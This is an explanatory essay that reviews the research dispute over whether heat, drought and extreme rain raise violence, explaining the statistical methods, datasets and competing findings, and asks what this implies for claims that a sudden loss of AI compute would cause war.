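# What the climate–conflict dispute teaches about claims that a compute shock would cause war

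## The question and the statistical tools

Economists and political scientists have disputed since 2004 whether heat, drought and extreme rain make violence more likely. One camp reports large effects that hold nearly everywhere, while the other replies that nobody has yet shown a general effect. The dispute matters beyond climate because weather gives researchers a rare chance to see what people do when they suddenly lose something they live on.

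The research therefore invites an inference about artificial intelligence. Scarcity of a vital input raises violence. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI systems run on, is a vital input. So a compute shock would cause war. (A compute shock is a sudden large loss of access to AI chips or data-centre capacity, through accident, embargo, export control or attack.) The inference rests on three claims:

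1. Scarcity makes some kinds of violence more likely.
2. The effect extends to war between states.
3. Compute behaves like the scarce things that researchers have studied, chiefly rain, water and harvests.

One can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A sound study of riots in farming districts can support the claim about scarcity and violence but provide no evidence about war between states, let alone about chips. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about a 34% chance.

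The idea that scarcity causes fighting is much older than the statistical research. *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (Koubi, 2025) traces it to Thomas Malthus, who argued in the eighteenth century that population would outgrow the food supply. In the modern version, growing populations and bad weather deplete water, land, forests and fisheries, and groups fight within and between nations to protect their share. Critics answer that people who run short of something can also trade, negotiate, adapt or invent a substitute.

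Even if all three claims hold, "would cause war" is too strong, because statistical studies measure changes in the chance of violence. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel 2014), a survey from the side of the dispute that finds general effects, compares the role of weather in conflict to that of rain in car crashes. Driver error or mechanical failure causes nearly every crash, but an error is more likely to lead to a crash on a wet road. Similarly, a compute shock could raise the risk of war without being enough to start one.

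### Kinds of conflict, and who counts them

In this literature, "conflict" has several meanings. Burke and colleagues separate interpersonal conflict, such as assault, murder and road rage, from intergroup conflict, which is violence or forcible contention between groups and ranges from riots and land invasions to civil war. Civil conflict is armed fighting between a government and a rebel group. Researchers usually count it when there are at least 25 battle deaths a year, and call it civil war when there are at least 1,000. An interstate war is a war between sovereign states, again usually with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A militarized interstate dispute is an incident in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and most of these stop short of war.

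The researchers who maintain the lists of conflicts set the thresholds for inclusion. *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) gives the rules for a list covering 1946 to 2025 that researchers in Uppsala and Oslo maintain together. A conflict enters it when fighting between a government and either another government or an organised opposition group causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Because deaths are counted by calendar year, thirty deaths between June and September qualify, but the same thirty spread from November to February do not if neither year reaches 25. A single bombing can be enough, as at Omagh in Northern Ireland in 1998. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) keeps a separate list, with the same threshold, of fights between organised groups when neither is a government.

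Conflicts between states are rare in these data. *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (Uppsala University, 2026) reports eight in 2025, the most since the series began, out of 65 conflicts that involved a government. That count includes conflicts with at least 25 deaths, not only those with at least 1,000.

The separate Correlates of War Project, whose lists go back to 1816, uses a stricter definition of war. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines it as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. In an interstate war, deaths from all the states involved count towards the 1,000, and a state qualifies as a participant if it loses 100 people or has 1,000 troops in active combat. For hostility below that level, the project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers threats, displays and uses of force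 between states from 1816 to 2014.

ACLED, an organisation that collects reports of political violence worldwide, records single events, such as a riot, an ambush or an air strike, each with a date and a place. A battle needs no minimum number of deaths to be included, and users decide for themselves which events add up to a war. So a study of riots using ACLED data and a study of civil wars using Uppsala data may both have "conflict" in the title, and they can reach different answers without contradicting each other.

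### Comparing a place with itself

The simplest test would compare hot countries with cool ones. Burke and colleagues reject it. South Africa and Nigeria have different climates, but they also have different histories, institutions and cultures, and a few control variables for income or politics cannot take out all of that. The standard design follows each place over time instead. Burke and colleagues credit Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti with bringing it into conflict research in 2004. In its plainest form the model is:

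conflict(i,t) = β × climate(i,t) + place constant(i) + period constant(t) + error(i,t)

Here i stands for the place and t for the period, often a year. Economists call the two constants fixed effects. The place constant accounts for whatever makes one place permanently more violent than another, and the period constant accounts for whatever affects every place at once. The coefficient β is the change in conflict that goes with one more unit of heat, rain or drought in the same place.

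An invented example with two districts shows what the constants do.

| Year | North: temperature (°C) | North: riots | South: temperature (°C) | South: riots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | 28 | 7 |
| 2 | 22 | 31 | 28 | 7 |
| 3 | 20 | 27 | 30 | 11 |
| 4 | 22 | 35 | 30 | 15 |

South is eight degrees hotter on average and has 20 fewer riots a year. Comparing the two districts would suggest that each extra degree reduces riots by 2.5 a year. Comparing each district only with its own average instead gives 3 more riots per degree. That estimate is too high, because year 4 was warm in both districts and something else, say a national election, set off extra riots in both.

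The period constant removes the election's effect, which is common to both districts and so drops out of the difference between them. Between years 1 and 2, North warmed by two degrees and had four more riots, while South's temperature and number of riots stayed the same. Between years 2 and 3, North cooled by two degrees and South warmed by two, so the temperature difference changed by four degrees, and the gap in riots shrank by eight, from 24 to 16. Both comparisons give a β of 2 riots per degree. These numbers fit the model exactly, but real data never do, and the error term accounts for the discrepancy.

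Two riots per degree is no use for comparison with, say, a change in the probability of civil war per millimetre of rain. Burke and colleagues therefore convert each estimate into a percentage:

effect per 1σ = β × σ(climate) ÷ average level of conflict

The symbol σ stands for the standard deviation of the climate variable within a place, which is roughly how far a typical year differs from normal there. In the example, every year is one degree from its district's average, so σ is 1°C. The average is 20 riots, so the effect is 2 × 1 ÷ 20, or 10% per 1σ. Studies use the local σ instead of degrees because a one-degree change is small for an American county's weekly average temperature but enormous for an African country's yearly average.

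Dividing by the average level matters just as much, because it can make a small change in probability look large when the baseline is low. An extra 0.1 in the probability of conflict is a 33% increase where the probability was 0.3, and a 1,000% increase where it was 0.01. Burke and colleagues cite baseline probabilities for Africa of 0.25 for civil conflict being under way and 0.012 for the outbreak of civil war. A 10% increase would raise these to 0.275 and 0.0132. When someone quotes a percentage for an event as rare as war between states, the first thing to ask for is the baseline.

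β also combines every route from weather to violence, because a hot year can spoil harvests, make people ill, drive them from their homes and shorten their tempers. Many studies have tried to isolate the economic route by using rainfall as a stand-in for shocks to growth. That works only if rain affects conflict through the economy and in no other way, an assumption that Burke and colleagues think is increasingly hard to defend. They estimate the total effect instead. This is a problem for the inference about compute, which needs the effect of scarcity alone, because a coefficient on temperature also includes heat's other effects.

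The model also makes assumptions that are easy to miss. Palandri, Concha Larrauri and colleagues, in *A Multilevel Bayesian Approach to Climate-Fueled Migration and Conflict*, point out that it gives each place its own constant but usually the same slope, which means assuming that a degree of warming has the same effect in North as in South. It also usually assumes a linear relationship, though conflict may increase only past some threshold. The usual significance tests assume normally distributed errors, but conflict data often consist of counts of rare events, which makes the tests less trustworthy in small samples.

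### Why weather

Researchers interested in scarcity could study poverty or recessions directly, as the early statistical work on civil war did. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011) explains the problem with this approach. A weak economy and civil war may be linked because fighting ruins the economy, or because some social or political failing causes both. Researchers therefore need an exogenous shock, a change that does not result from the conflict or hostility under study. Weather qualifies because no army or government chooses a drought, so if violence is more common in dry years, the violence did not cause the drought.

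Schultz and Mankin (2018) noticed in *Is Temperature Exogenous?* that although fighting does not change the temperature in the short run, it can change the temperature record. The Central African Republic had twelve stations in a global monitoring network when civil war broke out there at the end of 2012, and within months nine of them had stopped reporting. The builders of temperature data sets then have to fill the gap from stations further away, which makes the figures less reliable in the countries that conflict researchers most want to study.

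Comparing a place with itself also works better for sudden changes than for slow ones. A district last year is a fair comparison for the same district this year, but the district a century ago is not, because nearly everything else about it was different. Burke and colleagues call this arguably the central drawback of the method, since climate change is slow. It would matter less for a sudden loss of compute. The larger difficulty with compute is that governments often impose embargoes and export controls or launch attacks because they are already hostile to one another, so only an accidental loss would resemble a drought in this respect.

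### Pooling many studies

Wars are rare, so a single study's estimate often has a wide margin of error. A meta-analysis pools the estimates of many studies, and the simplest kind assumes that they all estimate the same true effect. Burke and colleagues use a version in which each setting has its own true effect. These true effects vary around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, τ, called the between-study spread. Each study estimates the effect in its own setting with some sampling error, which τ does not include.

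The spread, τ, affects how much weight each study gets. A study with standard error s has a weight of 1 ÷ (s² + τ²). If τ is zero, a study with a standard error of 2 percentage points counts nine times as much as one with a standard error of 6. If τ is 8 percentage points, it counts about one and a half times as much. The weights are closer to equal when settings differ a lot because even a very precise estimate describes only one setting.

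Uncertainty about the average effect is easy to confuse with the spread of effects across settings. Suppose, in another invented case, that a hundred studies, each with a standard error of 6 points, give an average effect of 6% per 1σ and a spread of 8 points. The standard error of the average is then 1 point, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 8%, so the average is clearly above zero. But in a new setting the true effect could lie anywhere from about −10% to +22%, and in more than a fifth of settings it would be negative. Three hundred more studies of the same kind would halve the uncertainty about the average but would not change the spread.

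To predict what will happen in a place that nobody has studied, a reader needs the wide range. Even that range is a fair guide only if the new place resembles those in the pooled studies and has suffered the same sort of shock. Studies of heat and rain, many of them from poor farming countries, give no range for a loss of computer chips in a rich country.

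## The case that climate shocks raise violence generally

The best-known evidence that scarcity raises violence comes from a meta-analysis that the economists Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel published in *Science* in 2013. They argue that research on climate and conflict is less divided than it looks, because nearly all the studies that can separate cause from coincidence find that violence increases when a place is hotter than usual or its rainfall is extreme. They report this for violence between individuals and between groups, in every major region of the world, and for unusual conditions lasting from an hour to a thousand years.

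They do not argue that climate is the only or main cause of conflict, or that every kind of weather affects every kind of violence. In rich countries, for instance, civil war is rare and does not depend strongly on climate. Their evidence from those countries concerns violent crime, police violence and changes of political leader.

### Sixty studies and one model

The meta-analysis included only experiments and studies that came close to being experiments. Most compared each place with itself at different times, and Hsiang, Burke and Miguel excluded studies that only compared hot places with cool ones. They also excluded results that held fixed something the weather itself changes. If drought leads to fighting only by making farmers poor, an analyst who compares dry and wet years at the same level of income will find that drought has no effect, because the comparison removes the loss of income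 that causes the fighting.

When a study failed this test but its data were available, they reran the analysis with the standard model. With data on Kenya, they got a result that matched other studies but contradicted the original author's conclusion. In other studies, some statistically significant results became marginal or lost significance, so the reanalysis did not always help their case.

They ended up with 60 studies by more than 190 researchers, using 45 conflict data sets. Some reach as far back as 10,000 BCE and concern the collapse of whole societies. Nobody can express a one-off collapse as a percentage change in risk, so the averages use only data from 1950 onward.

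| Effect per 1σ | Interpersonal violence | Intergroup conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, all climate variables | 2.3% | 11.1% |
| Weighted average, temperature only | 2.3% | 13.2% |
| Median, all climate variables | 3.9% | 13.6% |

The weighted average increase in intergroup conflict is 11.1%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 14%. The percentage increase in interpersonal violence is smaller, but it applies to many more incidents. The United States had more than two million violent crimes a year between 1979 and 2009, so a 2.3% increase would mean about 46,000 more crimes a year.

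Hsiang, Burke and Miguel put most weight on the agreement between studies. All 27 modern estimates of the effect of temperature linked warmer conditions to more conflict. If each estimate's sign were a coin toss, the chance of 27 heads in a row would be about 1 in 134 million. Burke made the same comparison in 2014 for 24 estimates from 19 studies, all of them positive (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2014). He put the odds at less than 1 in 100 million, although for 24 tosses they are about 1 in 17 million. Both calculations overstate the case somewhat, because studies of the same wars are not independent. The rainfall estimates agreed less closely, with 16 out of 18 pointing the same way.

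The median for intergroup conflict, rounded to 14%, became the headline figure. It is easy to misquote as 14% per degree Celsius, which can be badly wrong in either direction. An effect of 14% per 1σ means 28% per degree where a typical year differs from normal by half a degree, but 7% per degree where it differs by two degrees. The median also includes studies of rainfall, which isn't measured in degrees.

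For intergroup conflict, the authors estimated a between-study spread of about two-thirds of the average effect, or roughly 7 percentage points. The middle half of their estimated distribution of effects lies between 6% and 14%, and the middle 90% lies between −5% and 32%. About a tenth of the distribution is below zero. So their claim to generality is about the direction of the effect, and even that allows exceptions. They suggest that some of the variation is real, since poorer populations seem to respond more strongly, and that some comes from how researchers define conflict and measure the weather.

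When a study finds no significant effect of climate on violence, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel ask whether it could have ruled out a large one. For example, an estimate of 5% per 1σ with a 95% interval from −15% to 25% would not be significantly different from either zero or 20%, so it would be weak evidence for both sides. They say that two well-known studies that found little effect of weather on civil war in Africa had intervals wide enough to include effects as large as those in the rest of the literature. On this view, critics have often mistaken imprecise results for evidence of no effect.

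The authors expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four local standard deviations by 2050. At 13.2% per standard deviation, that would mean 26% to 53% more intergroup conflict than in a world without warming. This estimate holds only if people respond to decades of gradual warming as they do to one hot year. The authors found little sign that people in hot places had adapted, but they acknowledged that future populations might.

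### More studies, smaller effects

Burke and colleagues updated the work in a 2015 journal article, the survey of 55 studies introduced in the previous section. They first took each study's results as its authors preferred to present them, then reanalyzed 29 of the studies using a single model that included weather from both the current and previous periods.

The earlier period matters because a hot year might only bring forward a fight that would have happened anyway. If heat raises conflict by 10% this year and lowers it by 10% next year, it has only changed when the violence happens. If it lowers conflict by only 4% next year, the net effect is 6%. The effect can also be delayed, since bad weather late in one year can spoil the next year's harvest. Adding the effects for the two periods accounts for both possibilities.

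The averages changed little. A 1σ rise in temperature raised intergroup conflict by 11.3% and interpersonal conflict by 2.4% in the same period. Rainfall had a smaller effect on intergroup conflict, 3.5% over two periods. The similar results are limited confirmation, because the same three economists reviewed largely the same literature within about two years.

The 2024 update, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, draws on a larger literature and again links extreme climate to conflict between groups and between individuals, and now also to self-harm. The average effects are smaller than before but still highly significant. In *Climate change and conflict*, a column on the new results, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel put the number of studies at 80 and use the average effects to project that the change in climate by 2050 will raise group conflict by 4.9% to 9.8%, interpersonal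 conflict by 3.8% to 7.6%, and self-harm by 4.3% to 8.6%.

If these projections rest on the same two to four standard deviations of warming as before, they imply 2.45% more intergroup conflict per standard deviation (4.9% divided by two, or 9.8% divided by four). The same division gives 1.9% for interpersonal conflict. The International Growth Centre's *Does climate change cause conflict* also reports the intergroup result as about 2.5% more violence for a moderate worsening of the climate, with two to four times as much warming expected in many regions.

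In slides for a World Bank seminar on the paper, Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) give a different figure, a 5% increase in intergroup conflict per 1σ of heat. This is the median of 47 studies, compared with 21 in the 2013 analysis. The most likely explanation for the gap between 5% and 2.5% is that the first is a median and the second is an average that gives more weight to precise studies. If so, the precise studies tend to find smaller effects.

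How far the estimate seems to have fallen depends on which figures are compared. In the slides, it falls by roughly half, from 10% to 5%. Going from the 2013 average for temperature, 13.2%, to 2.5% is a fall of about four-fifths. Whether the early studies were an unrepresentative sample is discussed in a later section.

On the African baselines given earlier, an increase of 2.5% would raise the chance that civil conflict is under way from 25% to 25.6%, and the chance of a new civil war from 1.2% to 1.23%. In 2013 the authors counted an effect as important if it exceeded 10% per 1σ, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary. They also argued that even 3% would matter, because ordinary weather varies over about four standard deviations, which would change the risk by 12% from one end to the other. By that reasoning 2.5% still matters a little, but it is a much more modest claim than the one that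 made the 2013 paper famous.

### El Niño as a natural experiment

Most of these studies use local weather, but El Niño allows a test on a larger scale because it changes the weather across much of the planet at once. Every few years the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm (El Niño) or unusually cool (La Niña). During El Niño, most land in the tropics becomes hotter and drier, while the effects further from the equator are smaller and less consistent.

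Hsiang, Meng and Cane (2011), in *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate*, used this difference to sort countries into two groups. They counted a country as exposed if more than half its people lived where local temperatures rise and fall with the Pacific's for at least three months of the year. For each year from 1950 to 2004, they calculated the share of countries in each group where a new civil conflict began, and compared it with the Pacific's temperature from May to December. They left out 1989 because the end of the Cold War made it so unusual.

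In the exposed countries, the yearly risk of a new conflict was 3% in La Niña conditions and 6% in El Niño conditions. In the other countries it stayed at 2%. This difference between the groups is important evidence because if something else, such as a world recession, had coincided with El Niño years, it would probably have raised the risk in both. The timing also supports a climate effect. In the conflicts whose starting month is known, El Niño and La Niña years look alike until late in the year, when the Pacific has had time to affect the weather.

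The doubling is for the full swing from La Niña to El Niño, about three degrees in the Pacific, so it is not comparable with an effect per 1σ. In one of their main models, each degree adds 0.81 percentage points to the risk, with a standard error of 0.32. The effect was about the same size in a similar model that left out Africa.

Hsiang and colleagues estimate that El Niño may have played a part in 21% of all civil conflicts since 1950. They assumed that without swings in Pacific temperatures, the risk of conflict in exposed countries would have stayed at 3% a year, and counted the 48 conflicts beyond what that rate would produce. But 3% is the risk under La Niña, so the estimate compares history with a world of permanent La Niña. A comparison with a world that always had average Pacific temperatures would give a far smaller figure, because calmer La Niña years would offset the more violent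 El Niño ones.

Hsiang and colleagues also caution that about 40% of the extra conflicts might have begun later anyway, although that estimate is not statistically significant. They also report that many of the larger conflicts were old ones restarting. The poorest countries responded most strongly, but the data cannot show whether poverty made them sensitive to El Niño or sensitivity to El Niño helped keep them poor.

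A country is a crude unit for this work because El Niño can bring drought to one region and floods to another. Tyler Bagwell, a statistician at Rice University, and colleagues therefore recorded where and when each conflict began, in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Two undergraduates went through news reports in several languages, sometimes for an hour per conflict, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*. The data cover 1950 to 2023, and Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026) puts the total at 555 conflicts.

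Bagwell and colleagues again found a higher risk of conflict during El Niño than during La Niña, but the increase came mainly from places that El Niño makes drier. They found no credible relationship in places that it makes wetter. Hsiang and colleagues had suggested that some of El Niño's effect might come through world food prices. Higher prices would reach wet places as well as dry ones, so the new result points towards local drought.

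The risk also did not rise steadily with a region's exposure to El Niño, which suggests a threshold. That finding is less certain because it changed with the size of the areas the researchers compared, according to Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*.

They also studied the Indian Ocean Dipole, a similar swing in ocean temperatures that affects a smaller part of the world. Both of its extremes raised the risk of conflict in the Horn of Africa and parts of Southeast Asia. Co-author Justin Mankin told Inside Climate News that social, economic and political factors influence conflict far more than climate does. In his view, climate variability mostly affects when and where existing vulnerabilities lead to violence.

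### Why a bad harvest might lead to fighting

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel admitted in 2013 that they could not say which mechanisms produce the effect. They pointed out that statisticians had identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer by the 1930s, decades before anyone could explain in detail how it caused the disease. That is a fair defence of the claim that weather affects violence, but it does not justify applying the result to another kind of shortage, because whether the result carries over depends on the mechanism.

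The most popular explanation is that drought reduces the income people give up when they fight. Suppose a farmhand can earn 10 in a season and expects 8 from joining an armed group, after allowing for the danger, so he stays on the farm. If drought cuts his wage to 6, he does better by joining. Economists call the wage he gives up the opportunity cost of fighting.

But if the armed group lives off the same harvest, a drought may also reduce what a farmer can expect to gain from joining, enough to keep him on the farm. *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) links El Niño to growing conditions in areas of cropland and then to violence just after the harvest. In croplands with average exposure, a moderate El Niño reduced violence against civilians by just over 3% and fighting between armed groups by just under 3%. The proposed reason is that there was less to steal from farmers and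 less food for armies on campaign. A poor harvest can therefore lower violence as well as raise it, depending on the season and on what the fighters want.

Another explanation is that when production falls, so does tax revenue, which leaves the government less able to suppress a rebellion. Hard times can also widen the gap between rich and poor or raise food prices, and people may blame the government or a neighbouring group. These explanations could all be true at once, and they all begin with a loss of income.

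Heat can also make people more aggressive without causing them any economic loss. Researchers have found that in hot weather drivers honk more and police officers in training exercises are more willing to use force. In an experiment described by Burke and colleagues, Almås and colleagues varied the temperature of laboratories in Nairobi and Berkeley, California, while people played games, including one in which players could harm others. Players in Nairobi from politically disadvantaged ethnic groups behaved more destructively when the room was hotter.

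If lost income is what drives the violence, then protecting incomes should weaken the link between weather and violence. Several researchers have tested this by looking at what happened when a government introduced a support programme in some places before others. In simplified form, their model is:

effect of a weather shock = β + γ × programme

The programme variable is 1 where people have the support and 0 elsewhere. If bad weather raises violence, β is positive. A negative γ means the support weakens the link. The researchers compare the same places before and after the programme starts, as well as places with and without it.

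Three of the studies that Burke and colleagues review use this kind of design. Fetzer (2020) found that after India introduced a guarantee of paid public work in rural areas, poor monsoon rains had less effect on the Naxalite rebellion, a long-running Maoist insurgency. Garg and colleagues found that Progresa, a large cash-transfer programme in Mexico, weakened the effect of heat on homicide, but the effect returned to its original level over the next five years. Christian and colleagues studied suicide in Indonesia, where, according to Burke and colleagues, cash transfers cut the effect of poor rainfall by two-thirds.

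These results are consistent, but only Fetzer's concerns organised violence. The homicide and suicide results show that money can soften the effects of bad weather on desperate people, but they are much weaker evidence about why people join a rebellion. An employment guarantee also does more than replace lost wages, since it brings officials and public works into villages where the state may have been nearly absent.

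Irrigation gives a more direct test, because it protects the harvest itself. Gatti and colleagues found that poor rainfall led to conflict in Indonesia, but not where local irrigation was good. Similarly, Jia (2014) found that droughts in China between 1470 and 1900 had a weaker link with peasant revolts in places that had adopted the sweet potato, which tolerates drought. In India, however, Sarsons (2011) found that low rainfall and riots still went together in districts where dams supplied irrigation water and partly protected farm incomes, so something besides farm income must have linked the two.

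National wealth also seems to matter. Burke and colleagues divided Africa into one-degree grid squares and tracked each from 1989 to 2018. Hot years raised the chance of armed conflict far less in countries with higher incomes per head. A richer country may suffer less because its people depend less on the weather, or because its government can afford to help them or to put down a revolt. These explanations are hard to separate by comparing countries, because countries do not become rich at random.

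This evidence fits poor farming regions best, and even there the effect of a shock depends on politics. McGuirk and Nunn studied herders in Africa who move their animals with the seasons. When rain fails on their usual pastures, they have to move their herds onto cropland before the farmers have finished with it, which leads to fights. The effect is weaker where herders have more power in national government. Guariso and Rogall found that ethnic conflict in Africa was especially likely when a politically disadvantaged group received less rain than a more favoured neighbour. In both cases, shortage is more dangerous when the people who suffer it can expect little help from the state. These fights are mostly local, and the Joint Research Centre's *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026) rates climate as more relevant to them than to major civil wars or wars between states.

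## The case that no general effect has been shown

Many specialists on civil war rejected the conclusions of the 2013 meta-analysis. *One effect to rule them all*, a 2014 reply by Buhaug, Nordkvelle and 24 others, argued that research had not converged on "a specific and direct association between climate and violent conflict". It cited earlier reviews with similar conclusions. Meierding had found no consistent links between environmental change and conflict within states, and Klomp and Bulte had found little robust evidence that weather shocks start conflicts.

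The critics argue that no one has found an effect of climate on armed conflict that holds across places. This is weaker than claiming that climate has no influence, which Buhaug and colleagues explicitly decline to do. Suppose drought raises the risk of conflict by 20% in half of all districts and lowers it by 20% in the other half. If the districts are otherwise alike, the average effect is zero and studies of different districts contradict one another, even though drought changes the risk in every district. The critics want researchers to look for the conditions under which climate makes a difference.

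Buhaug and colleagues also doubt that an average over such varied studies means anything. The 2013 analysis pooled nonviolent land invasions, urban riots and major civil wars. The climate events ranged from heat waves to El Niño cycles, and the areas studied ranged from single municipalities to the whole world. They compare this to averaging the prices of apples and oranges bought in different places and years. Medical researchers can pool drug trials because the trials measure similar things in separate groups of patients, whereas many of the conflict studies cover the same African wars.

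The critics think pooling is worthwhile only if researchers study one kind of conflict and one kind of climate shock, at one scale, in places that do not overlap, with the same model throughout. That is a very demanding standard. The 2013 analysis also allowed the true effect to differ between settings, so it did not assume that every study measured the same effect. But the objection still has force, because the average depends on which kinds of conflict researchers chose to study. If they had written more papers about riots and fewer about civil wars, the figure for "intergroup conflict" would have been different, even if climate's actual effect on each was the same.

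Buhaug and colleagues also objected to the choice of studies and reran the meta-analysis in their own way, which the next section takes up.

### What the IPCC concluded

Both sides can quote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its fifth assessment, published in 2014, was the first to include a separate chapter on human security. Buhaug and colleagues cite that chapter's judgment that the research as a whole does not establish "a strong positive relationship between warming and armed conflict". That judgment is specific to armed conflict. *Conflicting messages* (Gleditsch and Nordås, 2014) notes that the same chapter reported robust evidence that climate change will increasingly threaten human security.

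The same assessment's chapter on emergent risks came to a different conclusion. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that that chapter gave conflict less attention and cited fewer studies.

The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2022, sounds less sceptical. Its chapter *Health, Wellbeing and the Changing Structure of Communities* calls climate hazards "a contributing factor to violent conflict", with high confidence. But the assessment also describes climate's influence as "relatively weak" compared with socioeconomic factors, again with high confidence, in a passage quoted in The Quint's *How politics not climate change is responsible for disasters*.

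Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the sixth assessment. The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs' *Should the Security Council Engage with Implications of Climate Change* finds compelling evidence in it that climate change is a risk to peace. Koubi reads it as saying that there is no direct connection between climate change and conflict. That goes further than the chapter's summary, which does not address whether the contribution is direct. The Toda Peace Institute's *What do we know about climate change peace and conflict* notes that the assessment's section on water-related conflict is much more cautious than other parts.

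The two assessments are easier to reconcile than these readings suggest, because a factor can contribute to conflict only weakly. The sixth assessment states with high confidence both that climate contributes and that its contribution is weak. Judging by these passages, the IPCC became more confident between 2014 and 2022 that the effect exists, but did not conclude that it is large.

### Drought where people are already vulnerable

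Some researchers think it was a mistake to look for one general effect. Von Uexkull, Croicu and colleagues (2016), in *Civil conflict sensitivity to growing season drought*, blame the lack of consensus on too little attention to context. They followed politically relevant ethnic groups in Asia and Africa from 1989 to 2014, using maps of where each group lives and satellite data on how it uses the land. For each group they measured drought during the growing season of the main local crop, so a dry spell counted only if it came when it could damage the harvest.

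Von Uexkull and colleagues found that, under most conditions, drought had little effect on the short-term risk that a group would take up arms against the state. It did make sustained violence more likely for groups that depended on farming, and for politically excluded groups in very poor countries. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where Buhaug works, describes the result as a higher risk of prolonging violence that is already under way. Von Uexkull and colleagues see a vicious circle in which drought and war each make a group more vulnerable to the other.

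The number of active conflicts can rise because wars last longer, even if no more of them start. Suppose two conflicts begin in a region every year and each lasts three years, so that six are under way at any time. If drought makes each conflict last four years instead, eight will be under way. A study that counts active conflicts would show a 33% increase, although the drought started none of them. Finding out whether a shortage would cause a war therefore requires a count of outbreaks.

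Other results suggest that the effect varies in size more than in direction. Koubi reports that Eberle and colleagues found that a 1°C rise in temperature increased the likelihood of conflict by 54% where farmers and herders live side by side, and by 17% elsewhere. Both effects are positive, so people who claim a general effect could cite them too. But a single average would badly understate the effect in the places where the danger is greatest.

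*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that most recent research supports a conditional view, with growing agreement that drought raises the risk of several kinds of conflict only where other conditions are present, such as a lack of wells and irrigation, dependence on farming, or ethnic discrimination. The reported effect is stronger for riots and communal violence than for major civil wars. The paper also cites studies of individuals, which found that during droughts people behave less altruistically, show more hostility to outsiders and are more willing to support political violence.

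Conditional effects are hard to trust because a determined researcher can nearly always find one. If a researcher tests 66 possible conditions, each at the 10% significance level, six or seven will look important by chance alone. *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini 2025), a study from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, addressed this problem by considering 66 social, political and geographical factors together and looking for patterns that held however the analysis was set up.

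The study covers 1991 to 2015 and combines eight world regions, four sizes of map square, three types of conflict and 14 ways of handling time. That makes 1,344 possible specifications, though some had too few conflicts to analyse. Michelini counted a place as in drought when conditions were at least one standard deviation drier than normal for that place and season. A machine-learning model then estimated how likely conflict would have been there without a drought.

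Drought's effect on the number of deaths clearly varied from place to place. There was weaker evidence that its effect on whether fighting occurred also varied, with about a quarter of specifications significant at the 10% level. When Michelini looked for what explained the variation in the effect on deaths, only the existing risk of conflict stood out. Its interaction with drought was significant in 17.7% of specifications, and no other factor's was significant in more than 10%. Factors that earlier studies had highlighted, including population, infant mortality and democracy, seemed to matter mainly because they raised that existing risk.

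Even the best-supported factor, the existing risk of conflict, was significant at the 10% level in only 17.7% of specifications. That is not far above what chance might produce, since a factor with no real influence could reach significance in up to about 10% of them. The typical effect was also small, and a quarter of the estimates were negative. Each extra percentage point of existing risk increased drought's effect on deaths by 0.25 percentage points. If drought left the death toll unchanged where the chance of conflict was 10%, it would raise the toll by about 10% where the chance was 50%.

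Michelini concludes that drought plays only a small part in armed conflict, even after allowing for differences between places. This does not refute von Uexkull and colleagues, who studied ethnic groups instead of map squares and sustained violence instead of deaths. A condition that matters only in one region or at one scale would also fail Michelini's test. Still, the study makes it harder to dismiss every weak average effect by saying that the effect must be strong somewhere else.

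### What eleven experts agreed on

*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) looked for common ground between the two sides by questioning them at length. The organisers picked 12 researchers from about 65 candidates to cover a wide range of disciplines and opinions, and 11 took part. The 11 included Burke and Buhaug, whom members of the panel described in New Security Beat as having been among the most vociferous opponents in the earlier dispute.

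Each expert read a shared collection of studies and was then interviewed for six to eight hours. The interviewer asked for probabilities. To reduce overconfidence, the interviewer also challenged the experts to explain how they might be wrong and had them consider extreme possibilities before giving a best guess. The experts then met for two days and could revise their answers afterwards. They considered only organised armed conflict within countries, on the grounds that suicides and world wars have fundamentally different causes.

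All 11 experts agreed that climate had affected such conflict over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced ran from 3% to 20%, and every expert's range of plausible values included 10%. These figures are not comparable with an effect per 1σ, which describes how one unusual season or year changes the risk. The experts were judging risk over a whole century, and they counted consequences as well as probability, so a drought that made a war deadlier would count even if it did not start the war.

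In *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, Hulme complains that the study is ambiguous about whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. The estimates include droughts and El Niño years that would have happened without global warming, so 3% to 20% is not an estimate of the share of conflict risk due to warming. This matters less for the argument about scarcity, because a drought is a shortage whether or not greenhouse gases made it worse.

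The experts also drew up a list of 16 causes of conflict. Each ranked the six most influential, giving six points to the first and one to the last. Four causes scored well above the rest: low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. Climate ranked low, but it came first in a separate ranking of the causes whose influence was most uncertain.

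The experts thought climate had its clearest effects on economic shocks and on societies' dependence on natural resources, which are the routes to conflict that a theory of scarcity would emphasise. But they judged both to be much less important for conflict overall than the four leading causes, and they thought climate had sometimes lowered the risk of conflict through these routes as well as raising it.

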